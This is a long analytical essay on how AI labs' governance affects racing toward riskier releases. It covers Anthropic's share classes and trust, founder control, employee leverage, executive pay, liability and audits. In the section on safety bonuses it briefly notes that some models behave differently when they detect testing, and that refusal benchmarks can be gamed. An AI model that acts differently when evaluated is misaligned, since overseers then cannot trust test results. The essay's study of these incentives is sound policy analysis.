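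Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, resigned in July 2026 after five years. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) linked his departure to a reorganisation that merged the safety and research teams, and gave no sign that he left in protest or lost unvested shares. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo about the change that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence" and that release cycles had shortened greatly. He expected the reorganisation to give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in launch decisions, which, if he is right, will give them more influence than anyone's resignation would.

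Resignations can also make a lab less cautious. Suppose managers delay a release whenever at least a quarter of a 100-person team objects, and 30 people are willing to object. If ten of them resign on principle, only 20 of the remaining 90 (about 22 per cent) will object, and the release goes ahead. The ten may still do more good outside the lab if they persuade lawmakers or the public.

No public evidence shows that employees changed a training or release decision by resigning or applying collective pressure. OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 followed security failures, and Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself. Staff may have argued for these decisions in private, since such conversations are rarely reported. But their publicly known wins concerned exit agreements, political spending and public statements, and a lab can concede on all of these without falling behind its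 rivals.

### When employees can sell

While a lab is private, its managers decide when staff can sell shares, how many and on what terms. OpenAI's employees have had more chances to sell than most. Hunt's *Greg Brockman Brushes Off OpenAI Leadership Changes Amid Shake-Up* (2026) mentions a $7 billion offer for employees' shares in August. Anthropic's sales as a private company were smaller, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Weighs Shareholder Sales In Mega-IPO, Breaking From SpaceX* (2026). Many OpenAI veterans may therefore already have enough money to risk a dispute with the company. The complaints about Leading the Future are consistent with this, but they began before the August sale and carried little financial risk anyway.

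A stock market listing takes away much of the managers' control over share sales. When Anthropic listed in November 2026, employees could sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day and another 35 per cent after the first quarterly results, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. Gulf News' *Anthropic falls up to 7% as insider selling fears grow* reported that the seven co-founders can't sell most of their stock for 365 days. Employees might therefore want good news before the first results, even if the founders would rather protect the price a year later. In the earlier example, employees who could sell 45 per cent of their shares would favour the early release.

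After those first sales, most employees must set the number of shares, the price and the date of each sale in advance. US rules require at least 30 days between making such a plan and selling, and Anthropic requires 60 for many employees. These plans should weaken the shared interest in speed that a single share sale creates, because staff who sell on different dates don't all need a high price on the same day.

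The plans could also help employees judge risks, because a company can more safely share news with people who can't trade on it. An adviser to Anthropic staff told Business Insider that the arrangement could make it easier for executives to discuss sensitive information. But this applies only to information that could move the share price, and the company still chooses what to share.

Anthropic has also given employees some votes. Its Class E shares go to staff other than the co-founders, carry no right to profits and allow votes only on "certain limited matters", according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). An earlier report, carried in Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026), described them as tie-breakers on some corporate issues. Votes could let employees oppose the founders without resigning,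 but breaking ties on corporate issues falls well short of having a say over when to release a model.

Veteran employees who can easily sell their shares should be more willing to object, but they can also retire more easily. The lab would then replace them with new hires, who would have the most to lose by objecting because none of their shares would have vested.

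## Does control by founders or trustees reduce racing?

A chief executive who could lose a shareholder vote has to consider what shareholders want. The founders of several AI companies hold shares with extra votes, so they are hard to outvote. At Anthropic, trustees with no financial stake in the company also choose directors. Leaders with this kind of protection can put safety ahead of profit and keep their jobs, but they are just as free to race.

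### Vision and private benefits

In *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016), Goshen and Hamdani argued that founders want control so that they can carry out plans that investors don't yet believe in. Suppose a founder thinks that a year of safety research costing $10 billion has a one in four chance of adding $100 billion to the lab's value, because cautious customers would then trust its models. By that estimate, the research is worth on average $15 billion more than it costs. Investors who can't judge the research might stop it after six months without results. A founder with control can finish it, and if it succeeds, every shareholder gains in proportion to their shares.

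Bebchuk and Kastiel took a much less favourable view of founder control in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017). A dual-class company has some shares with more votes than others. They accepted that a founder's control might help a young company, but expected the benefits to shrink as the business changed and the founder's skills became outdated. A founder can also sell shares while keeping control, and then bears less of the loss from a bad decision. They proposed that the extra votes expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to extend them.

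As with Jensen and Meckling's founder, a controller with a smaller stake has more reason to waste the company's money. A controller with 30 per cent of the shares who valued prestige at $1 billion would be willing to waste up to $3.3 billion of the company's money to get it, and one with 3 per cent would be willing to waste up to $33 billion. Shareholders in an ordinary company could respond by electing new directors or selling to a buyer who would replace the managers, but a controller can block both.

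Outsiders may struggle to tell which theory fits a particular founder, because a founder who simply enjoys building the largest model would also claim to be pursuing a vision.

### What happened at dual-class companies

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) compares US dual-class companies from the 1990s and early 2000s with each other, using the gap between the insiders' share of the votes and their share of the profits. Insiders with 60 per cent of the votes and 20 per cent of the profits have a wide gap. They can decide almost anything but bear only a fifth of the cost.

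Where the gap was wider, chief executives earned more, and managers more often made acquisitions that reduced shareholder value. Masulis and colleagues also estimated that an extra dollar of cash or capital spending was worth less to shareholders where the gap was wide, presumably because shareholders expected managers to use it badly.

The result for capital spending shows that protected managers' spending did less for shareholders, not that they spent more. Insiders also choose their own voting structures, so companies with wide gaps may differ from the others in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the four results point in the same direction and fit Bebchuk and Kastiel's theory better than Goshen and Hamdani's.

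Dual-class companies look better when judged by returns after a stock market listing. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, found that dual-class technology companies listed since 1980 beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while single-class ones trailed by 2.4 (Lichtenberg, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 2026). Investors may accept weaker voting rights only from the most promising companies, so the dual-class structure may not have caused the higher returns. Three years is also too short to test whether the drawbacks of concentrated control grow over time.

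### Who votes at Anthropic

Anthropic listed in November 2026 with five classes of shares. It said the design had no direct precedent among public companies, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC*.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9 per cent of general votes, between them | Yes |
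| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |
| E | Staff other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| F | Founder LLC, which the seven co-founders own | 50.1 per cent of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most directors | No |

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC, so any four of them can direct the single Class F share. Any four together held only about 6 per cent of Anthropic's shares before the listing. Lichtenberg reported that if most of the founders can't agree, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the public's votes.

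Founders leave the LLC if they quit Anthropic, die or sell too many shares, and Anthropic can remove them for "cause". But they can give away 98 per cent of their shares and keep their vote. A founder who did this would lose less than a tenth of a cent for each dollar Anthropic wasted.

The Class F share lapses once the LLC has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. This partly answers Bebchuk and Kastiel's objection, but the founders could still keep control for decades. Until the share lapses, other shareholders must have faith that the seven founders will do the right thing, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) put it.

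The trust's majority is weaker than it looks in the table. The trust directly elects three of the seven directors, and other shareholders, with the founders in the majority, elect another three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs its board, sits on that committee. KSL reported that she can because the trust's power makes Anthropic a controlled company, which is exempt from the usual rule that such committees must be independent.

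### Blocking a release or replacing Amodei

Suppose the trust's three directors want to stop a release that Dario Amodei supports. They need a fourth vote, so if the three directors whom the founders helped elect side with Amodei, the seventh director decides.

Even then, it isn't clear that the board would get to vote. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus sending such a decision to the directors. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but OpenAI's equivalent has a written power to halt a release. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can advise, and can replace their three directors with people more willing to object, but replacing them could take longer than launching a model.

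According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still vacant in October. The vacancy left three directors on each side, and Anthropic's charter at the time let Amodei, the chief executive, break most ties. By leaving the seat empty, the trust gave up the board majority that was supposed to be its main power.

Dismissing Amodei would also take a majority of the board. A conflict of interest would probably prevent him from breaking a tie, but a tie would leave him in place anyway. The trust therefore can't remove him unless the seventh director, or someone the founders helped elect, agrees.

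Amodei's co-founders may be a stronger check on him than the trustees. Any four of them could use the Class F share to vote him off the board at the next election, though they would need other directors to remove him as chief executive. They know the technology and would hear about a problem early. But the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI, and people that close may be slow to challenge each other.

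Neither the public nor Amazon and Google can change this structure by voting. Before the listing, ending the trust's special share required the trust's consent and large majorities of other shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the prospectus protects the trust less, because the founders could overrule it if employees supported them. If so, the trustees' position in a serious dispute would depend on staff who own shares. In OpenAI's 2023 dispute, staff sided with their chief executive.

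### Can the trustees judge the founders?

The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, so they avoid the conflict facing OpenAI's directors, whose foundation gains wealth as the company does. Their independence from the founders is less certain. Anthropic's board appointed the first five trustees, who then became responsible for choosing their successors. Frazier called the selection "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

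Nobody is well placed to punish the trustees if they are too lax about safety. Anthropic's lawyers have said that the company and large, long-standing groups of shareholders can sue them. The Harvard Law Review's *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that these are odd enforcers to rely on, because shareholders might sue trustees who cost the company money but are unlikely to sue them for allowing a profitable but unsafe release. The article also expresses doubt that trustees with one-year terms will come to feel responsible for the company, as directors of the more successful foundation-owned firms do.

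Little information about the trust is public. According to loops, neither its founding agreement nor a voting agreement that might limit its choice of directors was public in October 2026. Anthropic must notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. On most other matters, the trustees probably depend on what directors and executives tell them.

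The four trustees in October were the head of a global health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz thought they looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. An earlier trustee, the safety researcher Paul Christiano, now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. A former central banker may know more than most AI researchers about overseeing a powerful institution, but would find it harder to notice an inadequate safety test.

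Being listed on a stock exchange could help reduce racing. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, told La Nación that public companies face more questions and must disclose more, and that this might influence Anthropic as much as its special structure does.

### Why Anthropic chose this design

Anthropic told investors that its founders were "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". It also wants to keep powerful AI from a buyer who doesn't share that mission. After the founders' share lapses, directors will serve staggered three-year terms so that an unwelcome investor can't replace them all at one election.

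After OpenAI's crisis in 2023, investors and customers kept asking Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen there. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. A spokesperson told TheWrap, for *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, that Anthropic's trust could not remove the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, said stability was important but still thought a similar crisis was possible.

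This arrangement reassured investors because it protects both them and Amodei. A trust that can't suddenly dismiss a chief executive is less likely to destroy the company by mistake, but also less able to stop a chief executive who is moving too fast.

Anthropic has given up some sales. It restricted access to a model that was unusually good at cybersecurity, and it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could use the computing power for research and safety, The Straits Times reported. The restricted release is better evidence of caution, because a company that wanted only to win the race might also skip image and video generators and use the chips to train a better language model.

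### The pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company takes as its models become more dangerous. From 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It dropped this promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Under the new version, the company relies more on safety roadmaps and reports on its models' risks.

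The previous version required the board to approve any change after consulting the trust. The trust did not yet have a majority of the directors. At most three of the directors that loops traces to the trust could have been on the board in February, because Vas Narasimhan joined only in April. The Amodeis and a director chosen by investors held three other seats. There is no public sign that the trustees objected, but if they had, their directors could not have outvoted the rest.

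Anthropic's main reason was that a pause by one lab could make the world less safe. If careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose influence over how the technology develops.

Special shares can protect founders from investors who want more profit, but they don't stop OpenAI or Google from releasing a better model, so competition still seems to push founder-controlled labs to race. Political scientist Sarah Kreps raised a related worry in La Nación, asking whether labs would rethink their models' guardrails as less restrictive Chinese models became stronger competitors.

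Another explanation is that the founders used their freedom to do what they thought best. Anthropic contends that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*. Leaders who believe this would be reluctant to pause alone even if no shareholder cared about profit.

Anthropic's later delay somewhat supports this second explanation. In October, Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow frontier development on its own. But in November it postponed its next large training run without waiting for its rivals, so it evidently had some freedom to slow down despite competition. The delay may even be consistent with the revised policy, if Amodei thought Anthropic was far enough ahead.

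The revision does show that insulated leaders find it hard to bind themselves. A promise to pause is useful mainly when the people who made it no longer want to keep it. Nobody outside the company could enforce Anthropic's promise, and the directors who were supposed to supervise the company could approve its removal. A stronger pledge would need someone entitled and willing to block such a change.

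### Musk, Zuckerberg and Google's founders

SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet give their founders control without anything like Anthropic's trust. The figures for Meta and Alphabet are approximate and describe 2025.

| Company | Who has control | Votes | Shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | Elon Musk | 82.4 per cent | At least a third |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 61 per cent | 13 per cent |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Just over half | 12 per cent |
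| Anthropic | Any four of seven founders | 50.1 per cent | About 6 per cent |

The figure for Musk is SpaceX's forecast of his voting power after its listing. Almost all of that power comes from shares with ten votes each, so the figure implies that he holds at least a third of the stock, including award shares that he can vote but has not yet earned. He therefore bears a larger share of SpaceX's losses than the other founders bear of their companies' losses. He also has the fewest people to persuade, because his special shares elect a majority of the board and his total votes decide the remaining seats.

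Founder control, usually described as protection from greedy investors, can also protect a company from shareholders who want more caution, as it sometimes has at Meta. Activists tried for years to raise children's safety at Meta's annual meetings, and the company resisted them. In August 2026, it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue, The Straits Times reported.

Page and Brin can outvote all other Alphabet shareholders if they vote together, but neither runs the company. Sundar Pichai, a hired manager, does, and other shareholders can't force him out while the founders support him. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons, although no outside investor could have forced Page and Brin to accept the change. Two of the company's senior AI leaders pointed to global competition over the technology.

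### Amoral drift

In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued that public companies tend to lose their social commitments over time. This "amoral drift", as they called it, would be a reason to protect companies from their shareholders even when most shareholders are decent people.

Suppose a bidder offers to buy a careful lab and plans to make it reckless. A small investor would gain $1,000 by selling, but would give up $5,000 to prevent the harm if the decision were hers alone. She has only a one in a thousand chance of affecting the outcome, so she feels responsible for just $5 of harm and sells. If everyone reasons this way, the bid succeeds even though most shareholders would have preferred to refuse it. Directors who expect such a bid may make the lab reckless themselves to deter it. Many directors also believe they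 have a legal duty to maximise the share price.

Anthropic's structure deals with this problem quite well. A bidder who bought every Class A share would have only 49.9 per cent of general votes, and the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests against a high offer. Hart and Zingales themselves listed unequal votes and boards like those of charitable foundations among the possible remedies.

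*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that "superstakeholders" pose a greater danger than the people labs have guarded against. Superstakeholders supply something a lab can't replace and also have a stake in its future profits. They include leading researchers with shares, and cloud companies that invest in the labs they serve. They don't need votes, because they can withdraw their work or their computing power. The article uses OpenAI's crisis as its main example and predicts that both OpenAI and Anthropic will drift towards profit.

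The prediction is plausible, but some of the article's evidence is out of date. The article came out before Anthropic's founders got their special share and before the listing raised enough cash to make the company less dependent, for a time, on any one investor. Superstakeholders also don't always want speed. OpenAI's staff have pressed its president over his political donations, and many AI researchers care about safety. Anthropic dropped its pause pledge because it worried about what its rivals would do, a worry that has little to do with shareholders or suppliers and that a lab with no investors would also have had.

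### Weiss's objections

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Weiss is sceptical of the whole approach. He asks whether structures like OpenAI's and Anthropic's change decisions, and whether they do so without driving away the money and talent that responsible development needs.

Like Tallarita, he thinks that people who control a lab's capital, computing power or knowledge can make its official guardians give in. He adds that guardians may make worse decisions than the founders they supervise. A reckless release can result from a bad motive or from failing to notice a danger. Outsiders have fewer conflicts of interest but know less, so replacing a founder's judgement with theirs could remove the first cause but worsen the second.

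Weiss also doubts that capping investors' profits makes them more careful, as OpenAI's caps were meant to do until 2025. Suppose investors' shares would be worth $140 billion if a lab released a model now, while a long safety programme would leave them worth either $120 billion or $200 billion, with equal chances. Investors without a cap would choose the programme, which is worth $160 billion on average. If a cap limited them to $150 billion, the programme would be worth only $135 billion to them on average, and they would prefer to release now. A cap also does not restrain a cloud company that mainly wants to sell the lab computing power.

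Finally, he thinks special legal forms such as the public benefit corporation add little. Directors of ordinary companies can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts rarely second-guess them. This also means the directors of Alphabet or Microsoft can't fairly claim that the law forces them to race.

The objection about money looks weakest for Anthropic, which raised $81 billion at a price above its initial range. But Weiss claims that most AI start-ups couldn't bear the costs, and one very successful company doesn't refute that. His point about pressure is stronger, though it doesn't make formal powers useless. OpenAI's safety committee, for example, has asked for delays and got them. A guardian who can win small disputes may rarely have to choose between giving in and destroying the lab.

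### Does insulation magnify what leaders want?

These theories are compatible if insulation neither increases nor reduces racing by itself, but gives more weight to whatever the controller wants. In the two-lab contest, for example, the owners would spend $25 billion per lab. The table assumes that shareholders with some influence can close half the gap between the spending they want and what the manager wants.

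| Managers at both labs | Shareholders have some influence | Managers are fully insulated |
|---|---|---|
| Eager | 29.9 | 34.7 |
| Worried | 23.7 | 22.3 |

If a manager who is eager to race competes with a worried one, and both are fully insulated, the eager manager spends 33.1 and the worried one 21.3, so the eager manager's lab wins 61 per cent of the time. Giving every founder control would therefore make it more likely that the winner is someone who wanted to race.

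The claim that insulation from investors lets founders set the pace they want can't be tested by inferring their motives from that pace, because that would be circular. It needs separate evidence of what they want. An award pays Musk for building enormous computing capacity, which gives him a reason to expand. He used his control to combine SpaceX with a lab that was losing billions, as the claim predicts. Zuckerberg has said that spending too little on AI is a greater risk than spending too much, and Meta has expanded quickly. But in 2022 and 2023 he cut a spending plan after investors reacted badly, so even a majority of the votes did not insulate him completely.

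Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and built a company around safety, which suggests they would use their control to go slower. The November delay fits this better than the February revision does, unless their main aim was always to stay near the front of the race and be careful there. Mowshowitz read the prospectus as putting self-improving AI at the core of the business plan, so the founders' caution has limits that don't come from shareholders.

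Alphabet is weak evidence because Page and Brin rarely explain what they want from the race. Amazon and Microsoft have no controlling founder and have also spent heavily. Insulation from shareholders should visibly matter only where leaders and shareholders disagree, and for most of this boom shareholders have been willing to fund fast AI development. A sharp fall in AI share prices would be a better test. If insulation matters, Amazon and Microsoft should then cut back sooner than SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders should find it easier than most to keep paying for safety work that investors no longer support.

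## Would tying executives closer to owners make labs safer?

Founders with special shares can ignore what other shareholders want. The usual advice in corporate governance is instead to pay executives in shares and give shareholders more power over them. This should bring executives closer to the owner benchmark, but it makes outsiders safer only if owners want less racing than executives do.

Suppose a lab has finished training a model and 12 weeks of tests would be best for society. The owners would choose four weeks, because most of the damage from an accident would fall on other people. An eager chief executive would test for one week and a worried one for eight. If a new pay scheme moved each of them halfway towards the owners' choice, the eager executive would test for two and a half weeks, but the worried one would cut the tests to six. The contest model gives the same result for worried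 managers, whose spending would rise from 22.3 to 24.6 if their share rose from 2 to 20 per cent.

### What happened at banks

Banks are the closest well-studied comparison, because a bank's failure also harms people who never owned its shares. Laeven and Levine (2009), in *Bank governance, regulation and risk taking*, found that banks took more risk where shareholders had more power relative to managers, measuring that power by the size of the owners' shareholdings. They argue that shareholders have more to gain from risk than managers without shares do, and that large shareholders can push managers into taking it.

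They also found that the effects of capital rules, deposit insurance and limits on banks' activities depended on who owned the bank. The same rule could be associated with more risk at one bank and less at another. A safety rule might likewise work differently at SpaceX, which one founder controls, than at Microsoft, where no shareholder has control.

*Corporate Governance and Bank Insolvency Risk* reports a similar pattern in an international sample of banks from 2004 to 2008. Banks with more shareholder-friendly governance were closer to insolvency, with more bad loans and less capital to absorb losses. The link was stronger at large banks in countries with sound public finances, which suggests shareholders were counting on a government rescue.

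*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) calculated how much the chief executive of each of 95 banks with full data would have gained from a 1 per cent rise in the bank's share price at the end of 2006. The median gain was about $500,000. The paper then compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008.

Banks whose chief executives had more at stake did worse. A stake one standard deviation larger (about 4.7 times as many dollars) was associated with returns 9.6 percentage points lower, after allowing for the bank's size and some other differences. Return on equity (profit as a percentage of shareholders' capital) was 10.5 points lower. Share options and cash bonuses, which many people blamed for the crisis, had no such link with performance once the comparison allowed for other differences.

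These chief executives don't seem to have expected a crash. More than three quarters of them reported no sales of their shares, and the average loss on shares was $31.5 million. Fahlenbrach and Stulz suggest that the executives took risks that looked good for shareholders at the time but turned out badly.

The study can't show that the stakes caused the losses, because a bold chief executive might both hold more shares and run a riskier bank. The result also depends on measuring the stake in dollars. When Fahlenbrach and Stulz used the percentage of shares the chief executive owned, which is closer to *a* in the contest model, the link with share returns was not statistically significant.

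Other researchers think bank executives were serving themselves. The law professor Lucian Bebchuk told a US Senate subcommittee that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives at Bear Stearns took out about $1.4 billion and the top five at Lehman Brothers about $1 billion, although both firms collapsed (*Testimony of Professor Lucian A. Bebchuk*, 2012). He also cited Bhagat and Bolton (2011), who found that chief executives at other large firms that needed bailouts had cashed out more before the crisis than they lost in it.

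Bebchuk thought banks had two problems: executives were cashing out before bad news arrived, and they were taking risks that shareholders wanted. Making executives hold their shares for longer would have helped with the first problem but done little about the second, which Bebchuk thought would remain even if executives' pay perfectly matched the fortunes of long-term shareholders.

### How labs differ from banks

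Shareholders supply only a small part of a bank's funding, averaging about 7 per cent of assets at the banks Fahlenbrach and Stulz studied. Losses beyond that fall on lenders, depositors or the government that insures the deposits. Insured depositors have little reason to watch what the bank does. The owners of a lab that raises most of its money by selling shares bear more of the losses from an ordinary business failure. But a serious AI accident could do far more damage than the lab is worth, and most of the victims would have no financial connection to the lab.

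Regulators also make banks hold a minimum amount of capital, and there are long records of which loans went bad. Nobody has a comparable record for AI accidents, so a lab's board would struggle to tell whether a year without one was due to caution or luck. The bank studies are decent evidence that owners can want more risk than managers do, but they are a poor guide to how large the difference would be at a lab, or whether it would appear at one whose chief executive badly wants to win.

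### Pay that an executive can lose

Deferred pay stops executives from selling shares before the consequences of their decisions appear. Under one scheme Bebchuk described, an executive earns shares after a year's work but can't sell any for the next two years. A fifth of them become saleable each year after that, so the executive can sell the last ones after seven years. A further limit, such as a tenth of the executive's total saleable holding in any year, prevents someone with many old awards from selling a very large amount at once.

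Bebchuk also wanted to stop executives from hedging, which means buying protection against a fall in the share price. He opposed rules that release shares only at retirement, because they encourage successful executives to leave. The one-year limit on share sales by Anthropic's founders is simpler, but a dangerous flaw in a model could take more than a year to discover.

A clawback requires executives to return pay they have already received, and recovering money is often harder than withholding it. Bebchuk proposed keeping bonuses in a company account for several years and reducing them if the success that earned them was later reversed.

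Deferred shares still rise and fall with the owners' wealth. Pay protects outsiders only if the executive loses more than other shareholders do when a release causes harm.

Suppose a lab is worth $100 billion and its chief executive has $100 million of the shares. A careful release would leave the shares' value unchanged. A fast release has a 95 per cent chance of raising it by 4 per cent. It also has a 5 per cent chance of causing an incident that cuts the value by 20 per cent and does $100 billion of damage to other people, who get no compensation. The table shows the value of the executive's shares in millions of dollars.

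| Pay | Careful release | Fast release, no incident | Fast release, incident | Fast release, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | 100 | 104 | 80 | 102.8 |
| Four fifths forfeited after an incident | 100 | 104 | 16 | 99.6 |

An executive with ordinary shares prefers the fast release, as do the owners, who gain $2.8 billion on average while other people lose $5 billion. If the executive could forfeit four fifths of the shares, he or she would prefer to wait. Putting anything above 70 per cent of the shares at risk would be enough, and a smaller fraction would be enough for an executive who dislikes risk.

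The threat works only if the executive expects the board to carry it out. If directors blamed the fast release for only half of all incidents, its average value to the executive would rise to $101.2 million, and the executive would again prefer it. The executive would also gain $64 million by persuading directors that an incident didn't count. And once the executive has lost the shares, the scheme gives them no reason to avoid a second accident.

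Forfeiture also works badly against rare disasters. If the chance of an incident were 2 per cent, the fast release would be worth $101.9 million on average to the executive, even if an incident wiped out every share. The average would be the same if the damage to other people were $10 trillion, because the executive can't forfeit more than they have.

Ordinary owners would have no reason to adopt this scheme, since it would cost them an expected $2.8 billion. Directors who put a lab's mission first might adopt it, but it would only work if the executive had a large enough stake to forfeit. Sam Altman has no direct stake in OpenAI, and a new award would hardly matter to an Anthropic founder who already has $20 billion of shares. At SpaceX, Elon Musk has enough votes to choose directors who oppose the idea.

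Governments could require such pay. Bebchuk supported regulating how banks structure pay because taxpayers guarantee deposits, so shareholders keep the gains from risk while others bear part of the losses. He opposed dictating pay terms in other industries. AI labs have no deposit guarantee, but the same argument applies if their accidents mainly harm other people.

Pay rules for executives may also have side effects for more junior staff. In *Paying for Risk*, Sepe and Whitehead (2015) argue that such rules overlook how competition for talent affects the pay of other bank staff. A lab that made its researchers' shares forfeitable could lose those researchers to a rival that didn't, so the reform would work better if every lab had to adopt it.

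### Paying executives like lenders

Lenders gain nothing extra when a gamble makes a company enormously valuable, but they lose money if it fails. An executive to whom the company owes money is in a similar position. Economists call this debt "inside debt". It is usually a pension or deferred salary that the company may be unable to pay in full if it goes bankrupt.

Edmans and Liu (2011) argue in *Inside Debt* that inside debt, which is money a company owes its own executives, is better than a bonus paid only if the company stays solvent. Suppose a lab owes lenders $50 billion and its chief executive $20 million, with equal priority. If the lab fails with $30 billion left, each creditor gets about 60 cents on the dollar, so the executive receives about $12 million. If it fails with $10 billion left, the executive receives about $4 million. The solvency bonus would pay nothing in either case,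 so it would give an executive who expected bankruptcy no reason to care how much was left.

Edmans and Liu also found that equal proportions of debt and shares are usually inefficient. In most cases executives should hold proportionally more shares, because shares give them a stronger reason to work hard. Many chief executives already have inside debt. Edmans and Liu noted that some had more inside debt than shares, according to disclosures that US regulators required from 2007.

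*Regulating Bankers' Pay* (Bebchuk and Spamann, 2009) described bank executives' shares as a bet with borrowed money, which gave the executives a strong reason to underweight losses. It proposed linking pay to preferred shares and bonds as well as ordinary shares. If a risky loan would add $2 billion to the value of the shares but take $3 billion from the value of the bonds, an executive paid a percentage of the shares' value would approve it, while one paid the same percentage of the combined value of the shares and bonds would refuse.

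These schemes protect people who have put money into the company. Gete and Gomez (2018) studied harm to other firms. When a troubled bank has to sell assets cheaply, it can push down the value of what those firms own. In their model, banks borrow more than is best for society if neither their shareholders nor their executives take this harm into account. An AI accident could similarly harm the public without costing the lab's lenders anything.

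Liability could make inside debt more useful. If courts awarded $70 billion to victims in the first bankruptcy above, and their claims ranked equally with the lenders', $30 billion would have to cover about $120 billion of claims. The executive would get 25 cents on the dollar instead of 60, so they would have a personal reason to care about the victims' losses.

### Bonuses for safety

A company can also tie executives' pay directly to safety results. It then doesn't have to wait for a disaster to adjust their pay, but executives will have a reason to improve whatever the company measures, whether or not the model becomes safer.

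Suppose executives get a bonus if a model refuses at least 95 per cent of 200 dangerous requests, and it currently refuses 180. They could earn the bonus by training it to refuse ten of the requests it now answers. The model might still answer one in ten dangerous requests that aren't on the list.

Other measures have similar weaknesses. A bonus for having few incidents discourages people from reporting them. If the bonus depends on money spent on safety, managers can reclassify product work as safety work, and if it depends on weeks of testing, they can repeat easy tests. Even executives at an honest lab could earn a bonus for a dangerous model, because some models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested.

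An outside evaluator could make safety bonuses harder to game by choosing new tests after the lab has finished training the model. The lab could also delay the bonus for several years and cancel it if the model turned out to be dangerous. Staff should not lose money for reporting problems. The lab could pay them for each serious problem they find, though they might then exaggerate small ones. Safety bonuses are probably most useful for tasks that are easy to check, such as fixing a known security flaw by a certain date.

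### Making owners pay for the damage

Liability changes what the owners want. In the earlier example, the fast release was attractive because nobody compensated the victims. If courts made the lab pay for all $100 billion of damage, an incident would leave its shares worthless. The fast release would then cost the owners an average of $1.2 billion, so they would prefer the careful one. An executive with ordinary shares would prefer it too, even without a special forfeiture rule.

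Under full liability, tying executives closer to owners would make this lab safer, because it would give a chief executive who wanted the prestige of launching first a financial reason to wait. Partial liability could also be enough, but only if courts made the lab pay more than $56 billion.

People can already sue a company that injures them, but they generally have to show that the company was responsible. That would be difficult if even the developers could not explain a model's behaviour, or if a criminal had misused it. Limited liability also caps what owners can lose, so they would still choose the fast release if the chance of an incident were only 2 per cent. Compulsory insurance could charge a lab for that risk in advance, although few insurers could pay a trillion-dollar claim.

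### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Audits might reveal a danger before it causes harm, whereas liability comes afterward. They mainly affect the conflict between executives and the people who oversee them, because executives know more about their models than directors or governments do. Audits reduce the conflict between owners and outsiders only if somebody who cares about outsiders can act on the findings.

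In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside specialists, called embedded evaluators, continuing access. These evaluators should be harder to mislead than an auditor who visits once a year, and they might notice a problem during training, before the model is ready for release. But the promises are voluntary, and a lab that can end an evaluator's access has some power over what the evaluator is willing to publish.

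Independent audits required by statute, such as those in Illinois's SB 315, can bind a lab more firmly. Once a legal duty is in force, a company can't drop it because a rival is catching up, the way Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. An audit's value still depends on who chooses and pays the auditor. A firm that earns $5 million a year from a lab might hesitate to write a report that could end the contract.

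The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also includes audits, but it relies on what President Trump called "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The one-page accord describes four layers of checks. Companies should monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent auditor or evaluator, and assign a committee of independent directors to oversee the results.

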